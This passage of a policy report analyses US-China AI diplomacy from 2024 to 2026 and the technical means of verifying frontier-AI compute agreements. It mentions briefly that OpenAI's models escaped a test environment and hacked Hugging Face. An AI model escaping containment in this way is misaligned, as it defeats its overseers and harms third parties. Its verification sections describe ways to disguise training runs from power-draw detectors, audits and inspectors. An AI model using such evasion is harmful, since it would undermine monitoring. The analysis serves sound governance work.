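The main result of that period came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and both governments then announced that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls this the most significant advance among otherwise modest outcomes. China's position had shifted somewhat, since two months earlier it had declined to join about 60 countries, including the United States, in endorsing a blueprint for responsible military AI.

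However, the statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the systems that inform that decision. If AI software wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to restart official AI talks when they met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Bessent announced the agreement first. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun then confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. At that point, the agreement was only to hold talks.

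Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. The technology moved quickly in that time, with OpenAI releasing its first reasoning model and DeepSeek releasing R1.

The first session took place during a round of trade talks on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent called the talks "very successful". China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation system, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but its spokesman gave no details of the discussion.

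The setting of the talks may affect the bargaining. Security officials and diplomats ran the American side of the AI talks in 2024, while in 2026 the Treasury secretary negotiated on both AI and tariffs with the same Chinese counterparts. That makes it easier to trade a concession on AI for one on something else, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

### Washington, September 2026

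Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of outcomes afterwards. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the AI items from the White House's list. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) contains the AI items from China's list.

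| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | the two countries "established" them | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
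| Incident channel | both countries "agreed to establish" one | both countries "agree to establish" one |

The two governments' wording is so close that officials almost certainly negotiated it together. Apart from Trump's preferred name for the technology, the main difference is the date. An October meeting would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. The phrase "next exchange" implies that both governments count the September session as the first.

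The purpose is modest, since two governments can exchange views without changing what they do. The lines on AI also do not mention distillation, although three American agencies had accused Chinese developers of it earlier that month.

The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will sign a memorandum "as soon as possible" on preventing crises and communicating during them. The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but it could help if an AI system caused a military accident.

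The leaders sounded further apart than their texts. Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should learn from each other, "not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The second remark was probably aimed at American chip controls. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) noted that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails and has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

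#### One channel or global rules?

China has long wanted global AI rules negotiated through the United Nations. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo whether the new channel, which looked more like Washington's narrow approach, meant that China was changing its position. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main venue and that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly, the Russian news agency Sputnik reported. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

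Trump has refused this. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI. So far, Beijing has accepted the format Washington prefers without getting the one it wants, although it gave up nothing by doing so.

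### How would the incident channel work?

The two governments have said very little about the AI channel. Berkowitz reported that some people compare it to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a pair of teleprinters. The 1963 memorandum that created that link was much more specific than anything published about the AI channel. It named the cities the cable would pass through and provided for a backup radio circuit. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on when to use such links, for example after an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

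Bessent has said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. But by 17 November neither government had said who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after one was sent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The threshold for warning the other government is hard to set. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, they hacked Hugging Face, an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing would clearly have wanted a warning. Whether Washington should warn Beijing about an escape that OpenAI contained within an hour is less clear, since the warning would also reveal to a rival what the model could do. If the threshold is too high, a warning may come too late, but neither government will want to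 comply with one that is too low.

The channel would also work better if each country had a domestic law requiring developers to report dangerous model behavior quickly to the national government, which can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. California's usual 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents is far too slow for a model spreading across the internet. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but a model can misbehave without causing such an incident.

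Even a well-designed channel does not help if the other side will not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would be most useful in a similar crisis, when an escaped model might look like a deliberate attack and each government would have reason to distrust the other's explanation.

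### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would bring the talks closer to the work of frontier developers than the September texts did. But this was an American expectation, and comparing methods would not oblige anyone to test their models.

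Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Three accounts of what they said about AI differ considerably.

The official Chinese version is the most cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view and doesn't say that Trump agreed. It reports that the two agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but it reports no agreement on AI. The Foreign Ministry's summary of Xi's remarks, published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), has almost the same sentence about AI.

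BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes much further, reporting that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. This is weak evidence for an agreement, because BigGo Finance doesn't say what the guardrails are and Xinhua doesn't mention them. BigGo Finance also reports that the leaders agreed to extend their trade truce beyond January, whereas a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne indicates that they left the truce's fate to a later meeting. The leaders may have used the phrase "minimum guardrails", but it isn't a commitment anyone can hold them to.

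#### Bessent's account of the military understanding

The most specific claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the day after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

Bessent first said the understanding was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. The second is narrower, because a commander could approve an operation and leave every later choice of target to software. No White House text seems to settle which version the leaders meant. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding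 would work.

"Involved" is vague too. A person with two seconds to approve a computer's choice of target is involved, but has little chance of noticing a mistake. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, adopted in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is also flexible. So the broader version of the understanding might change American practice, but the narrower one probably wouldn't.

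The agreement Bessent described may be real, even though Beijing has been silent about it. Xi has raised human control at all his recent meetings on AI, and in 2024 he accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons. But China published the nuclear principle and hasn't published this one, so the Lima statement remains the stronger commitment.

#### Did the AI dialogue meet in November?

It isn't clear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. It was still due on 17 November. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate meeting of officials, so there is no list of participants or stated result.

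The leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange. In September, The Korea Times interpreted the White House's deadline as a reference to the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said the summit would "advance" the dialogue. Officials may also have met privately. Either would satisfy the wording of the September texts, but a few minutes of a leaders' meeting can't replace technical talks on how to test models.

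### What has either side given up?

Neither government has given up much. Xi and Trump would presumably each want humans to control nuclear weapons whatever the other did, since a computer that started a war by mistake would endanger its own country first. A government gives up some secrecy when it uses a warning channel, but it can choose when to do so. Promises like these require little trust because neither side gains much by breaking them.

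The subjects missing from the agreements would all require larger concessions from one side or the other. Slowing development or loosening chip controls would put the American lead at risk, and ending unauthorized distillation would deprive Chinese developers of a cheap source of training data. We can't tell from the record whether bargaining could slow the race, because the governments haven't publicly offered each other anything on these subjects. The record does show that they can agree on shared risks while competing in other areas.

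Bessent likewise told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also welcomed the new limits on remote access to chips.

Beijing went ahead with the summit days after Washington announced those limits, but this is weak evidence that Washington can tighten chip controls without damaging talks on AI safety, because Xi had other reasons to attend. China was hosting the APEC summit, the two sides had yet to finish a deal on tariffs, and Trump said at the meeting that the United States doesn't support Taiwan's independence, according to Xinhua. Walking out over chips would have put all of that at risk. The chip rule may still do harm later. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts list it among the things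 that could test improved relations, along with the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington.

### Useful first steps or empty words?

Analysts who welcome the agreements mostly value the contacts they create between officials. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said after the September summit that working-level talks and crisis mechanisms could make stability less dependent on the two leaders' friendship. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), which quoted him, reported no major breakthroughs from the summit. Xiao, at Tsinghua University, thinks practical cooperation can exist alongside competition and mistrust. Fudan University (2026) judged that the May summit had already moved AI talks into a more pragmatic framework. All three views come from Chinese institutions, which rarely criticize Xi's diplomacy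 in public, but the argument about contacts doesn't depend on that.

Expectations in the United States were lower. Before the first session, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought the two sides were unlikely to solve any major problem, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. He thought they might at best agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Even that would have been useful, since the two sides need to specify which models an incident channel covers. Neither government has announced a definition of a frontier model. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* described Xi's visit as more pomp than substance.

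Each view has some historical support. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had been negotiating over tests since 1958, so the hotline didn't make the treaty possible. The 2024 Geneva talks between the United States and China are less encouraging, because the two governments met once and then let the process lapse. The 2026 dialogue has already had one formal session and the attention of both leaders, which is a slightly better start. For it to do more than keep relations friendly, officials will have to work out the details that the leaders left out.

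### Which promises could outsiders see kept or broken?

Outsiders can check whether the governments hold meetings and sign documents, but they can learn much less about what happens inside a military command.

| Promise | Who has announced it | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an AI dialogue in or by November 2026 | both governments | a date, participants and a statement; none was clear by early December |
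| Set up a channel for AI incidents | both governments | an announcement that it is working; alerts might stay secret |
| Sign a military crisis memorandum | China's Foreign Ministry | the signing, though "as soon as possible" sets no deadline |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear use | both governments | almost nothing in peacetime |
| Keep humans involved in major military operations | Bessent | little, because a strike looks the same whether or not a human approved it |
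| Establish "minimum guardrails" | BigGo Finance's report | nothing until somebody says what they are |

The incident channel is the best early test of whether the agreements have any substance. Either government could name the office responsible for the channel and describe the incidents it covers without revealing anything about its models. If a serious incident became public and the affected country had received no warning, that would be good evidence that the channel had failed.

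Trump and Xi have another chance to settle such details in mid-December, when they plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. In July, American officials were already planning to use the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between the two leaders, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. Tariff cuts and the trade truce will probably take up much of the meeting, and it is unclear how much time the leaders will spend on AI.

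## Could an agreement on frontier AI be verified?

Inspectors could probably verify a limit on very large training runs within a few years, if both governments let them into data centers. A limit on distillation, or on other fine-tuning of existing models, would be much harder to check because the work can take hundreds of times less compute. Most devices for checking what a chip is doing are still prototypes, and nothing Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2024 or 2026 gives either side the right to inspect the other.

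### What could an inspector see?

| What the agreement limits | What an inspector could observe | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | how many chips a site has, what they are doing, the developer's training records | a run disguised as ordinary service to customers |
| Stocks of AI chips | serial numbers, sales records, buildings, power lines | smuggled chips in small groups |
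| Dangerous capabilities | a model's answers to test questions | a model the developer keeps back |
| Release of weights | a public download | a private copy on a portable drive |
| Distillation | requests to the teacher model, the student's training data | requests sent through resellers |

Inspectors can rely on capability tests only if they know what the developer's chips are running, because the developer could give them a harmless model to test and use a different one elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, therefore divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the developer's declared work is genuine and allowed, and that nobody is using large numbers of chips for undeclared work.

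### How much compute would a violation take?

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's maximum, the run needs roughly 7,700 chips for 90 days.

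Fine-tuning the same model on 57.6 billion distilled tokens would take about 7 × 10²² operations, or 22 chips running for 90 days. Alibaba's alleged campaign would have collected that many tokens at 2,000 per exchange. The 7,700-chip cluster could finish the fine-tuning in six hours. Even at the higher estimates of 270 to 720 billion tokens, it would take only about 100 to 280 chips for 90 days.

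Memory can matter more than speed for a job this small. Ordinary full fine-tuning takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 3,200 gigabytes for 200 billion parameters. That is the memory of 40 H100s, though methods that train only a small add-on to the model need far less.

A limit of 10²⁵ operations would catch the first job, but the second falls below it by a factor of more than 100. The distiller still needs a pretrained base model, but it can download one trained before the agreement. The teacher's owner can watch for suspicious traffic and has a better chance of noticing distillation than an inspector at the student's data center.

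### Checking a sample of chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made the proposal from which much of the later work starts. It has three parts:

1. At random moments, each chip saves a copy of the model weights in its memory and records a *hash* of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors check that this record would really have produced the saved weights.
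3. Governments track chips from the factory, so that inspectors know which ones exist and can pick some at random.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run to detect it. If the run used a share q of a country's chips, the probability that s random checks all miss it is (1 − q)^s, assuming every chip involved has saved some evidence. In a country with a million chips, a 90% chance of detection would take about 300 checks for the 7,700-chip run and about 105,000 for the 22-chip run.

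Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch training runs of 10²⁵ operations worldwide. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 checks per inspector per year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit excluded small training runs and fine-tuning from the proposed system, partly because policing them would mean monitoring people's own computers.

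The chip's own record is the weak point, because someone with unlimited physical access can usually defeat a chip's security. Shavit therefore relied on inspectors to find signs of tampering. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features.

### A draft treaty

The most complete draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

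Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the register every 90 days. They would also give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips.

The draft has a separate rule for fine-tuning existing models, which it bans above 10²³ operations. The 57.6-billion-token job is below this limit and would be legal with the inspectors' approval, while the larger distillation jobs would be illegal. A cheat who stayed within the 16-chip limit could do the smaller job in about four months. The draft makes this harder by also limiting an unmonitored cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which is too little for full fine-tuning of the 200-billion-parameter model but enough for the lighter methods.

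These limits would stop frontier development rather than slow it, since DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An agreement with higher limits could use the same inspections and would be easier to verify, because the forbidden training runs would need more chips.

### Which methods are ready?

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip registers | records exist, but no shared US–China register does | smuggled chips |
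| Satellite images and power data | in use | show where a data center is, not what it runs |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | routine at nuclear sites | need the host's permission |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | programs exist in other fields | loyal or frightened staff |
| Location checks by signal delay | prototype | show where a chip is, not what it runs |
| Electrical sensors on chips | laboratory prototype | false alarms and corrupted recordings |
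| Network taps and recomputation | pilots under way | other routes for data to leave |
| Chip records of model weights | idea | need secure chips and new firmware |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The two governments could therefore start with inspectors and cameras and add other devices when they are ready.

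#### Where is the chip?

A server can estimate how far away a chip could be by measuring how long it takes to answer a signal. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometers away. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check fails if someone copies the chip's secret key and lets another machine in Singapore answer for it.

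*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated chip tracking on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has nevertheless called the tracking requirements in the US Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

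The bill may produce weaker checks than its supporters expect. The version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits, according to the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. The law would also cover only exported chips under American jurisdiction, whereas a treaty would need to cover chips inside the United States and those that Huawei makes in China.

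#### What is the chip doing?

Inspectors need a record made while a chip is running, because a chip that ran a forbidden job can look the same as any other afterwards. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can wipe a surface and find traces of enriched uranium long after someone removed it.

One way to get such a record is to measure the electricity a chip uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering prompts. A detector then flagged anything that differed from those recordings. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

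False alarms could still overwhelm inspectors at a large site. At the same rate, 7,700 chips would produce about 875 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should produce.

The detector's alarm threshold also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work, the detector completely missed one of the disguised training runs and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chip while they made the recordings. The test used a model of only 168 million parameters, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat the detector.

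Two earlier tests used detectors trained on examples of forbidden work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reached 97% accuracy, and a test by Rahman and Tajdari on nine types of chip reached 98%. Kimpson notes that detection in the second test fell to 43% against one disguise that wasn't in the training examples.

Reinforcement learning may be harder for all these detectors to identify. If a developer generates the model's attempts at problems on one group of chips and updates the model on another, the first group may appear to be serving customers.

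#### Recording the traffic

Inspectors could also record the data that enters and leaves a data center. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that compute a hash of everything passing through the cables. An inspector could later demand the original data for some of the hashes and check that it matches. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

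The inspector can then rerun a sample of the declared work on a trusted machine and compare the results. If an operator falsified 1,000 records and the inspector reran a random 0.5% of all records, the inspector would have an over 99% chance of catching at least one false record. Recomputation works only if the operator has to declare everything. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore combines it with memory wiping, in which a chip fills its memory with known data to show that it has no room for a hidden program.

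The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of H200s. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around chip features and monitoring devices until such research has made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is fairly optimistic that serious effort could make data-center verification possible within a few years.

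Joint tests of verification devices would help because neither government will rely on one that only the other has examined. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty didn't take effect until 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. American and Chinese researchers have begun to discuss something similar for AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust.

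### Would inspectors learn too much?

A developer has good reason to fear that an inspector might steal its model, and a government won't want foreigners in a military data center. Arms control offers two ways to limit what inspectors learn. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain factories, and x-ray some of them, without entering the factories. The START I treaty of 1991 counted each missile of a given type as carrying a set number of warheads, so neither side had to count the warheads on every missile.

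An AI agreement could similarly count every chip as if it trained models full time. A site with 7,700 H100s would count as doing one training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations every 90 days. This rule would reveal nothing about the models, but it would also restrict chips used only to serve customers.

Researchers in both countries think technology can protect secrets during verification. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing states' and firms' secrets. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, points out that cryptography can already prove something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such proofs are much more practical for small computations than for frontier training, for which Shavit (2023) found them far too inefficient.

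The MIRI draft would allow less intrusive inspection of military sites and other sensitive facilities, which makes them an obvious place for a government to hide a forbidden training run.

### What happens when training gets cheaper?

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take less than 10²⁴ in about three years and could fall below even MIRI's limit. Moonshot has already trained a model close to Grok 4 in capability with perhaps a hundredth of the compute.

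The parties could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new training method, and what they learn can spread without anyone transferring chips. A compute limit is thus better for delaying AI progress by a few years than for stopping it.

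### Could a country hide a data center?

The table below combines MIRI's judgments about finding clusters with the speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip used above.

| H100s in one place | How hard to find? | Time for the 2.4 × 10²⁵ run | Time for the smaller distillation job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | easy | 1 week | half an hour |
| 10,000 | probably fairly easy | 10 weeks | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | unclear | almost 2 years | 2 days |
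| 100 | probably hard | 19 years | 3 weeks |

A secret site large enough to train a new frontier model in a few months is therefore fairly hard to hide. The 7,700 chips alone would draw over five megawatts, and cooling would add more. The chips for the distillation job would draw about 15 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. More efficient training would weaken this protection. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the 1,000-chip site could match the larger run in 11 weeks.

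Smuggling also leaves gaps in any register of chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China by late 2025. If Beijing gathered 100,000 of them in one place, satellite images would probably reveal them. It could spread them over 100 sites, but coordinating one training run across that many sites would be slow and difficult.

Workers could also report violations. If a secret data center needs 200 workers and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With five workers, it is 5%. The MIRI draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, though a worker in China would take an enormous risk by contacting foreign inspectors.

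A tip also has to lead to an inspection. The MIRI draft gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but only after every member of the treaty's Executive Council agrees. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

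### What if inspectors catch someone cheating?

The most credible penalty is that the other country stops complying too. In the two-country game with a 10% risk of disaster, a country does worse by cheating than by complying once the chance of detection exceeds 44%. Inspectors with good access could probably exceed that for a run on thousands of chips, but not for a small distillation job. They would also have to detect the run before it gave the cheating country a decisive lead.

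Under the MIRI draft, the response to cheating starts with measures such as extra monitoring, surrender of hardware and sanctions, with cyberattacks or military strikes allowed as a last resort. Neither government could easily threaten to strike the other, since both have nuclear weapons, but Washington could respond to cheating by tightening its chip controls in steps. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues for using threats to encourage a mutual deal on the pace of AI, but Salib expects China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. Penalties therefore can't make up for terms that Beijing considers unfair.

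Detection doesn't always restore compliance. Inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The two governments argued for five years before the treaty collapsed. An AI agreement would need a much faster procedure, because a 10,000-chip site could finish the frontier run in ten weeks. The MIRI draft gives an accused country five days to explain itself.
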